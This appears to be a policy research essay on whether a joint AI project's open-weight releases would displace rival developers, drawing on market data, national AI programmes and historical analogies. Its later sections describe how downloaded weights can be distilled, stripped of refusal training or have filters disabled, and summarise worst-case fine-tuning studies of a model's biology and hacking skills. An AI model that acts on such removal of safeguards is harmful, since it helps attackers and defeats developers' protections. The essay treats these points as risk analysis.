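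The Chinese lead might have grown faster without gpt-oss, though this can't be tested. Still, OpenAI gained users with one good release and no follow-up, but did not visibly take them from its competitors. A joint project would do better to release a steady series of models in several sizes, each better than the free alternatives when it comes out.

### Funding

Share prices quickly reflect how investors expect a release to affect a company's future profits. Taboga compares the market's reactions to R1 and K3 by measuring how much each share price changed over a few days around each release, from the first day's close to the last day's. The R1 window opens four days after the release because investors took that long to react.

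| Change in price | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

The DeepSeek and Moonshot releases alarmed different investors. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, and investors sold Nvidia because they concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. They were wrong about demand, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. Moonshot priced K3 close to the American models, so investors had no reason to expect lower spending on chips. But K3 added a credible supplier, and the companies that lost most were two Chinese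 startups with similar products. Before K3, Zhipu had the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also train strong open models, but their shares hardly fell, and Xiaomi's rose 3.9 per cent. Taboga attributes this to their cloud servers, phones, shops and social networks, through which they can earn money from AI no matter who trained the model.

The American figures fit this explanation less well. Alphabet's shares fell further than the futures on Anthropic, although Alphabet has one of the largest advertising and cloud businesses in the world and Anthropic has no comparable second business. The comparison is rough because those futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

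Taboga presents the figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what the releases caused. Both windows fell in an earnings season, when company results also move share prices. The K3 window also coincided with a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. A fuller event study would estimate how each share normally moves with the market and subtract that movement. A crude substitute is to adjust for the 4.4 per cent fall in technology shares worldwide during the K3 window, which leaves Zhipu down by about 31 per cent and Alibaba up by nearly 4 per cent.

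Zhipu's shares were also exceptionally volatile. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that they rose 32.8 per cent in a single day in June, when Washington also ordered a suspension of top American models overseas. Their fall of a third in July looks less unusual after that rise. Because Zhipu listed only in January 2026, the table can't show whether R1 also hurt startups of this kind.

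### Did the losses stop anyone?

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Xu in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. That was four weeks after the K3 window closed. The release is limited evidence of resilience because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu had paid for that model's expensive initial training before its shares fell. The improvement came from post-training, in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks.

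At the end of August, Zhipu said that work on its next base model was under way, according to 李 (2026), in *智谱业绩会*, a Chinese report on its results call. In November it released GLM-5.4, its first flagship with a new internal architecture, which would normally require a new base model. It also said that it would soon release a much larger model and that it planned to publish GLM-5.4's weights, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

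Zhipu did not lose its customers either. Its annualised revenue from selling access to its models rose from $1.0 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August, a period that included the K3 launch, according to *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). K3 may even have helped Zhipu. KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* describes how some customers, remembering the scramble for access to K3, tried to reserve Zhipu's computing capacity in advance when GLM-5.3 came out.

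Zhipu depends on investors. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that it took in 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and spent 2.1 billion on research. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share awards, grew to 1.96 billion yuan. But a fall in the share price costs the company money only when it sells new shares, and the effect then depends on how much it needs to raise. At the end of August its shares traded at more than ten times their January offering price, and the company was worth 556 billion Hong Kong dollars, or about $71 billion. A year of losses at the first-half rate would be roughly $580 million, which Zhipu could cover by issuing new shares worth less than 1 per cent of the company. Its share price would have to fall by another nine-tenths before it needed to sell even a tenth of the company to cover the same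 loss.

Other Chinese laboratories were also raising money. In the days after K3 came out, Moonshot was reportedly planning to list its shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual revenue of about $300 million. DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Investors seem to have treated the open releases as a sign that these companies would do well, even though others could copy what they released.

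In his April 2026 Interconnects essay, Lambert called these startups' finances precarious and predicted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would all show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they kept publishing their strongest models. He expected investors to begin punishing that choice as training costs rose from millions of dollars to billions, but they had not done so by December 2026.

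The companies have started to raise prices, which helps them last longer. Zhipu's average price for model access more than doubled in the first half of the year, and its gross margin on that business rose from slightly below zero to 25 per cent. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price rise that Mozilla has recorded for an open model. A good free model from a joint project, served by many competing hosts, would make such increases much harder to sustain, and Zhipu's shareholders would then have to fund its research for longer.

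Few laboratories have given up training their own base models, and free models were not always the reason. The best-known example is 01.AI, the Beijing startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In early 2025 it stopped training very large models and turned to business software that runs on DeepSeek's models. It began this change shortly before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the original cause, although DeepSeek had already published V3, the model R1 is built on, in December 2024. At most, free models gave the company something to build on once it had decided it couldn't afford to keep competing.

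In February 2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he expected more cases like this, because open models have many more suppliers than closed ones and only the most successful get any use. He expected that many small and medium-sized developers would have to find a niche or a new business plan.

Meta lost the most ground but did not stop training. After Llama's use on hosting platforms collapsed, the company stopped updating and supporting it, and in 2026 it released its new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Other causes probably contributed, including the disappointing Llama 4 and the rising cost of training. Any conglomerate whose open model was overtaken by a joint project's releases might well respond the same way. Outsiders would then have one fewer strong open model to copy, but the conglomerate would still be advancing, and inspectors would find its work harder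 to follow. Companies can also return to open weights. Mozilla noted in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had just done so.

More companies published strong models after R1 than before it. OpenAI released gpt-oss, Nvidia expanded its Nemotron family, and Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all released capable models in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek had shown that a small laboratory could come close to the frontier, which may have encouraged other developers more than its low prices deterred them. K3 does not seem to have slowed the leading developers either. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place, though the company may have planned the date long before.

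### Staff

The strategy also assumes that researchers will leave an outside developer once a free model has undercut it. Nobody appears to have traced where researchers went after an open release, and the departures that journalists and analysts have reported do not support the assumption well. In his April essay, Lambert mentions prominent departures at Qwen and Ai2 and blames the rising cost of keeping up. Qwen was by far the most widely used open family at the time, so its researchers were leaving the leading developer of open models. The August newsletter in which Nolan reported DeepSeek's fundraising also cited new data showing that Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the richest companies in the world, was becoming less able to keep elite researchers. People with rare skills change jobs for many reasons, and it is not clear that a competitor's free model has been one of them.

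Supporters of the strategy could argue that free models turn would-be model builders into model users. A startup that can download a strong model has little reason to hire a team to train one from scratch, and can put its engineers to work on a product instead. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did roughly this when it fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one. Fortune reports that developers have made more than 300,000 adaptations of Qwen models. If even a few of those developers would otherwise have joined a frontier lab, the free models have drawn talent away from the frontier.

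The opposing argument is that people learn to build models by adapting them. Anybody with a rented chip can fine-tune an open model, examine how it works and publish the results, which students can't do with a closed model. Open models are now standard in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* reports that 87.2 per cent of 2026 papers comparing several families of models include an open one. Some of the researchers who wrote those papers will go on to work at leading laboratories, which will spend less time training them.

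The value of these skills to a leading laboratory depends on how much progress comes from improving existing base models rather than training larger ones. Zhipu reported a 50 per cent gain on its own coding benchmark from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 with no change in the base model (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Although the company measured the gain itself, the result suggests that small startups adapting other developers' models do work similar to what improves leading models. People drawn to a released model could therefore spend a few years working on it and then join outside developers as experienced staff.

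Governments have tried to draw scientists away from dangerous work before. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea, so they offered grants for civilian research. To find out whether the grants worked, Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian scientists about their willingness to leave for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state.

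*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a December 2004 lecture by Ball, describes a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Of those who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

Half of the scientists had received grants, so the two groups together should average about 18.5 per cent, but the summary gives 21 per cent for the whole sample. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, though weighting or missing answers might. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people who knew most about building bombs. The scientists also reported only what they would consider, and few people who consider emigrating do it.

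The comparison between the two groups may also make the grants look more effective than they were. Scientists who win Western grants are likely to have better prospects at home and more contacts in the West, so they might have been less tempted by Iran even without a grant. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would be fairer, but only 12 per cent of the sample, perhaps 70 or 80 people, had been rejected. Ball's figure of 25 per cent combines them with the larger number who had never applied.

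Even if the grants halved the temptation, they did so by giving scientists an income, which a free model would not give a researcher at a failing laboratory. The closest Russian equivalent to displacement is the collapse in state funding, which created the danger that the grants were meant to reduce. A joint project that bankrupted outside developers and offered their staff nothing would repeat that collapse without providing anything like the grants. The obvious remedy is for the project to hire them. It could also fund civilian research elsewhere, but it would have to choose the recipients carefully.

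Such money can easily go to people it was not meant for. In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up its own scheme to employ former Soviet weapons scientists on commercial projects, and claimed to have reached more than 16,770 of them. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 97 of the projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on them did not claim any weapons experience.

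Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes also told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists and keep their facilities running, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The money went to scientists who stayed at the institutes, so it supported the institutes too. If the joint project paid for harmless research at an outside laboratory, it could likewise end up paying the salaries of the team it had hoped to break up.

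## Which outside developers would carry on regardless?

National AI programmes are funded by the state and have no customers to lose, as was true of Russia's weapons institutes. A good free model may even persuade a government to spend more on its programme.

A reader replying to Taylor's post on open models argued that releasing a strong model could draw a government into the race, using China as the example. Suppose the Chinese government believes it is too far behind to catch up, so it spends its money on protecting itself from foreign AI instead. Someone then publishes a strong model, Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the frontier, and the government decides that the race is worth joining. The example is dated because most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, but the reasoning applies to any government that is behind.

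A company that is behind might be tempted in the same way, but the free model would also reduce what it could charge. A government would lose little or nothing, and it might believe, as the reader suggested, that the first country or coalition to get far enough ahead will win the economic and military contests that follow. Such a government cares about the size of its lead, which isn't in Taylor's formula for revenue.

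### How much can a government download?

A rough formula for a government's decision needs four quantities. Let V be the value to the government of having its own frontier model, u the part of that value it already gets from a free one, p its chance of success and C the cost. Training is worthwhile when

p × (V − u) > C.

A release encourages training by raising p, the chance of success, and possibly lowering C, the cost, but it discourages training by raising u, the value a developer already gets from the free model. A government that values its own model at $20 billion, expects to spend $5 billion and gives itself a 20 per cent chance of success won't try, because its expected gain before costs is only $4 billion. If a release doubles that chance to 40 per cent and the cost stays the same, the government will try unless the free model already gives it more than $7.5 billion of the $20 billion.

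These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the answer depends on how much of what a government wants a downloaded model can provide. Governments usually want independence from foreign suppliers, security or openness, and a free model provides some of these much more fully than others.

### Independence

In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models from scratch (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The models were meant to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

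The ministry strictly enforced its requirement that models be built from scratch. A modified foreign model does not count as Korean however good it is, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using an encoder (a component that turns images or sound into a form the model can process) whose weights came unchanged from Alibaba's Qwen, The Asia Business Daily reported. The encoder had no licensing restrictions, but Naver had not reset the weights and retrained them on its own data, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

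By August 2026 the best Korean model in the competition, from Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Leading American models scored between 61 and 63, and the 95 per cent goal would have required more than 57, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one at about that time, so a foreign open model would have beaten Korea's best by roughly 13 points. (The ministry then eliminated Motif, partly because users found the other teams' models more useful.)

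Officials responded by asking for more money. From 2027 the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme. It would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, and companies would have to match the investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). By comparison, the ministry expected to spend about 120 billion won on renting chips for three teams over six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

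Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in a Korean question-and-answer session that he thought matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that Korea could build a model about as good as China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The government is therefore willing to spend billions on a model close in quality to those it could already download.

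Some Korean experts do expect displacement. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports a Korea University professor's view that companies and public bodies would probably abandon the original national models once a Korean frontier model existed. The professor therefore concluded that the money might be better spent on the frontier programme alone.

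South Korea is also one of the nine founders in MacAskill's design for a joint project. Membership would give it votes and a claim on the technology, so it could give up its own programme without depending entirely on someone else's goodwill. That might persuade Korea to do so, even though a free model has not.

France, where Mistral is based, is not among the nine. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that relying on Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. It recommends that European governments, which buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, favour European developers of open models. It acknowledges that Mistral's models trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token. Government customers could keep a company in business after a free model had taken its other customers.

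### Security

Defence ministries have further reasons to distrust a free model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama's licence prohibits most military uses, and that a country shouldn't plan its defence around software it might lose the right to use. A joint project could solve this problem by releasing its models under a licence with no such limits.

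They also expect security agencies in the leading countries to stop releases once open models become useful as weapons, leaving countries that rely on them further and further behind. A joint project would also withhold such models, because its safety tests exist to hold back dangerous abilities. Korea's science minister gives responding to cybersecurity threats as one reason for the frontier programme, and Ryu says that officials and companies saw the competition differently after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A model weak enough at hacking to pass the safety tests would be of little use to a ministry worried about cyberattacks.

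Money limits these governments more than free models do. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Korea's $3.5 billion, fully matched by companies, would pay for about two-thirds of the 2027 cluster. The memo concludes that no mid-sized economy can keep up alone and several should build frontier models together. If they did, rising costs would have led to one strong outside developer instead of a handful of weak ones.

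### Openness

The Swiss AI Initiative trains its models for a different reason. It says it began in December 2023 with a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running for a year. It released the first version of its model, Apertus, in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, the same month Moonshot launched K3.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* lists openness about data and training among the project's main purposes, along with independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty.

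Some users of Apertus, the Swiss open model, would probably accept a substitute. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and any good model on the canton's own servers could do that. Bajour, a news site in Basel, chose it partly because the editors know what they are building on. To attract users like Bajour, a joint project would have to publish its data and methods too, which would help its rivals far more than releasing the weights alone. It has little reason to do so, because Apertus isn't trying to reach the frontier and so doesn't shorten the time the project can safely pause.

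### Singapore switched to a free model

Singapore did roughly what Korea punished Naver for doing. In 2023 it launched a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars, then about US$52 million, to develop its own expertise in language models. It trained the first models in its SEA-LION family, designed for South-East Asian languages, from scratch. Training the larger one took 256 chips for 26 days, or about 160,000 chip-hours. Leslie Teo, who runs the work at the national programme AI Singapore, told Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* that the team avoided building on Llama 2 because Meta had not disclosed its data sources, which might have raised copyright problems.

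The team later changed its mind. SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025) summarises Teo's account of a second phase, in which the team continued training the best existing open models on regional data because this cut costs. In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, further trained on 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text. By May 2026 it relied even more on existing models. The documentation for its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists only distillation from a larger Qwen model and merging, which combines the weights of several models.

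Singapore's national AI programme keeps several suppliers. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions of SEA-LION based on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss Apertus, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents the 2025 release as a move away from Meta, whose models were also free. If one supplier stops publishing or changes its terms, Singapore can use another. A joint project that drove the other suppliers out of business would remove this protection, and might persuade Singapore to start training its own base models again.

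Free models clearly replaced Singapore's own base model. But a minister, Tan (2025), said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION was never meant to compete on global leaderboards. Singapore wanted a model that understood its region, and it could get most of that by adapting someone else's. Its switch is good evidence that free models displace small public programmes, but little evidence of how governments that want to reach the frontier would respond.

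### GPS was free, and Europe built Galileo

The United States has already given away an expensive, strategically important technology, its satellite navigation system GPS. Both soldiers and civilians used GPS, and for years the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 1996 the president committed the country to providing GPS worldwide free of direct charges, and Congress wrote the commitment into the defence act for 1998, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that the degradation would end that night, which would make civilian positions up to ten times more accurate (Clinton 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*).

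Europe already had plans for a system of its own. In 1999 the European Commission's *Galileo* listed problems with relying on foreign navigation systems: Europe did not control them, they did not fully meet civilian needs, and users might one day face excessive charges. The American decisions resolved much of the complaint about performance. The Commission worried about charges even though American law already promised free service, which suggests that such a promise from a foreign government carries little weight in these decisions.

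Europe built Galileo chiefly for independence, according to the European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo*. Europe had also tried something closer to Singapore's approach with EGNOS, which corrects GPS signals for uses such as aviation. But Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* notes that EGNOS still depended on GPS and calls it a patch.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though GPS was already free. An early estimate put the investment at less than €3 billion over ten years, but the eventual cost was several times that. Two years after the United States improved GPS, Via Satellite (2002) reported that Galileo was expected to cost €220 million a year to run. Europe had hoped that private companies would finance much of the system, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007. Companies would have struggled to earn back their investment while GPS was free. The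 European Union paid for Galileo with public money, and it began offering services in 2016.

China launched the first satellites of its own navigation system, BeiDou, in 2000 and completed global coverage in 2020. China had even more reason than Europe to avoid depending on a signal run by the American military.

One of Europe's objections to relying on GPS was that the United States could degrade or withdraw the signal at any time. Published weights reduce this concern, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it. But it would still depend on the joint project for the next model, and a model becomes outdated much faster than a navigation signal does.

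### Intelsat's members built rivals too

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for the joint project, tried to prevent rivals by sharing ownership. Its members invested in the satellites and received service, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data. Under the first agreements, in 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and members could not set up regional systems. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered a rival system anyway, but concluded that their technology was not good enough and bargained for better terms.

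Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and allowed separate systems under certain conditions. A member planning its own international satellites had to consult Intelsat first to avoid significant economic harm to the shared system, but Intelsat's assembly could only make recommendations. Regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat, the Arab countries' Arabsat and Indonesia's Palapa, competed with Intelsat in the 1980s. Fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

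Forethought still counts early Intelsat as a success because it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while the Soviet alternative stayed tiny. Ten years would be more than enough for a joint AI project that wanted to pause for a year or two. But Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted while its other members lacked the technology to leave, and giving outside developers a strong model to start from would shorten that period for an AI project.

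Intelsat's members had a vote, a share of the profits and a formal duty to consult, but these were not enough to keep them loyal once they could build their own satellite systems. Intelsat also charged for its services, so its history doesn't show whether free access would have made a difference. GPS was free but gave foreigners no control, and they built alternatives. Several European governments similarly developed their own uranium enrichment.

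### Covert programmes

A government that trains a model in secret doesn't sell it, and probably wants the dangerous abilities that the joint project's safety tests would hold back. Displacing other developers could affect such a programme only by reducing the published research it can copy or the number of experienced people it can hire.

If bankrupt startups stopped publishing papers and code, covert teams would have less research to draw on. The project's releases would make up for some of the loss, since those teams could start from a finished model.

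At first, a state laboratory could hire the staff of failed startups cheaply. Later, if fewer companies trained frontier models, fewer people would learn how, and a secret programme couldn't advertise for those who did. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of chips and data.

If chip inspections work as well as the AI Futures Project expects, they would account for nearly all of the slowdown in such a programme, and making research or staff slightly scarcer would add little.

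Displacement could also make secret work harder to notice. Korea's programme has a public budget and public test scores. If a free model made such a programme look wasteful, a finance ministry might cancel it while the defence ministry kept a smaller, secret one.

### Who might stop?

The odds below are rough judgements of what would happen if the joint project published a competitive model every few months for three years and governments did not rescue companies that ran out of money.

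| Outside developer | Chance that it stops training its own base models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that sell access to open models | About 1 in 3 | They would lose pricing power, but investors have been patient |
| Conglomerates | About 1 in 10 | They earn money elsewhere, though many might stop publishing |
| Public programmes for local languages and services | About 9 in 10 | Adapting a free model is cheaper, as Singapore found |
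| Public programmes for open research | About 1 in 4 | Weights without data and code do not meet their aims |
| National programmes for independence or security | About 1 in 20 | They want control, and a release might encourage them |
| Covert programmes | Close to zero | They have no customers, and the weights would help them |

The public programmes most likely to stop are far from the frontier, so their stopping would hardly lengthen a safe pause. Startups are more promising targets because two of them, Moonshot and Zhipu, make some of the best open models in the world. If they stopped, the project would gain time until the next-best outside developer caught up.

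That gain depends on the Chinese government letting them fail. Beijing could fund Moonshot for much less than a comparable new laboratory would cost, and the company would then no longer need to make a profit. The European Union did something similar in 2007, when it took over the cost of the Galileo satellite navigation system after private finance fell through.

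## What could outsiders do with the released weights?

The outside developers a release is meant to displace would be among the first to download it. They could train the model further, train their own models to imitate it, generate training data with it, and use it to help with their research. People who don't build models could download it too, including a few who want to break into computer networks or make a pathogen.

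### Starting from a finished model

A developer that fine-tunes published weights skips pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. The developer also inherits the post-training already done on those weights.

How much a developer saves by starting from released weights depends on what they want to add. Knowledge of a single subject takes little training to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on 550 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on one subject. Their heaviest round of fine-tuning used about 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the pretraining total.

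Improving a model's general problem-solving costs more, because it takes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training rewards whatever worked. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how capable outsiders could make OpenAI's gpt-oss, assuming an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Neither figure measures what a leading laboratory would save, and nobody appears to have published one that does. But Zhipu got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model, which suggests that a skilled team can make a lot of progress from a fixed starting point.

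In distillation, a developer writes a large number of questions, collects the released model's answers and any written reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Its model can come close to the released model's level but will rarely pass it this way.

Owners of closed models can resist distillation because they can see who is using their models. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts against its Claude models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by restricting users' ability to edit the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning. The joint project could not impose such restrictions on published weights, because the copies would run on machines it doesn't control. Published weights also give outsiders more information to train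 on, because they provide the probability of every possible next word as well as the word the model chose.

American officials already blame distillation for some of China's progress. The US trade representative's office regards it as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the officials are right, Chinese developers have already distilled better models than any the project would release, and an older model would add little. A pause could change that if the project cut outsiders off from its newest models, because the latest one it had published might then be the best model left to distill.

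Training a released model to copy a stronger one doesn't always improve it. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on a stronger OpenAI model's successful solutions to hacking puzzles, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve. They think this is because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar tasks.

A released model can also write training exercises for another model. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 plant mistakes in correct technical documents, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Developers would otherwise have to pay experts to write such material. Even after this training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at spotting errors.

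The last use is automated research, in which the released model writes training code, runs experiments and analyzes the results. This use matters most to a project that wants time to pause, because it could speed up all of an outside developer's other work. The benefit grows with the number of copies the developer can run, but those copies use chips that the developer also needs for experiments.

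OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss did not test for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was far below the company's danger threshold in that area and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. A joint project that copied their approach and tested only biology and hacking could approve the release of a model that was harmless to the public but very helpful to the project's rivals.

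### Who has the chips to improve one?

Developers adapt open models in large numbers. By August 2025, they had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Fortune's later count for Qwen is nearly twice as high. But most derivatives are adapted to one task or language, or compressed to fit on smaller machines. Few are better all-round models than the originals.

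People who hold a model's weights today "can use it but not improve upon it", Scott Alexander writes in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He was among those who objected when OpenAI planned in 2016 to be open about everything. At the time, they expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who got hold of one could become a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing.

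That is true of nearly everyone. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item about the release of Moonshot's model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of seventeen Nvidia H100 chips. Using the model to answer questions takes additional memory, and training it further takes much more.

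Alexander's point is weaker for the startups, conglomerates and national programmes that the joint project is worried about, because they are among the few dozen organisations that can improve a large model. The released weights would most help organisations with plenty of chips but no strong base model, such as a national programme like Korea's or a covert one.

Even they would gain only what the project's release adds over the best model they could already download. But if the release adds little, it won't displace outside developers.

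### What testing before release can show

Testers first ask a model questions about dangerous subjects and compare its answers with those of human experts. They also set it practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and check whether it refuses harmful requests.

Open-weight models need a further check because anyone who downloads one can change it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, guidance from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends full-access audits, in which testers modify the model to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

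According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the larger model to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Wallace and colleagues trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist material, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. They compared both with three strong open models and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. In OpenAI's biology tests, the biology version scored one point above o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on everything else. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's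 R1.

The hacking version improved slightly at best. Without hints, neither that version nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its High capability threshold in both biology and hacking, and that an existing open model matched it on most biology tests.

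Few developers test their models this thoroughly, but even these results will become outdated. The testers used small training sets, fairly simple tools and the methods of August 2025. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss that month still has it and can combine it with better training techniques, better software for running it as an agent, and data generated by stronger models. Testing before release can therefore estimate what people could do with the weights at that time, but it gives only a guess about later years.

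Wallace and colleagues point out that the comparison with existing open models also has a flaw. A series of releases might add a lot of danger even if each one adds only a little. Suppose the project publishes a model every few months, each 5 per cent better at some dangerous task than the best open model at the time. Each release would look marginal, but after ten of them open models would be 63 per cent better at the task. If displacement works, the problem gets worse, because the best existing open model will usually be the project's own previous release.

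OpenAI could defend gpt-oss by saying that it added little to what outsiders could already do with other open models. A joint project could not easily say this about a model good enough to take customers from every other free model. It would have to show that its model was ahead in general usefulness but not in dangerous skills. That may be possible in biology, but it is harder in hacking, because customers want programming ability, which hackers also need. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures in hacking tests to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and struggling with tools. Any developer would want to fix those for its ordinary customers.

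### Nobody can recall a copy

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can remove these safeguards. AISI describes removal as quick and cheap. Developers can also publish content filters alongside a model, but users can switch them off. Closed models have further protections, such as monitoring and banning users, but these require the owner to control the servers.

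On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The order cut off access at once, but no government could have done the same to gpt-oss, whose weights were already public.

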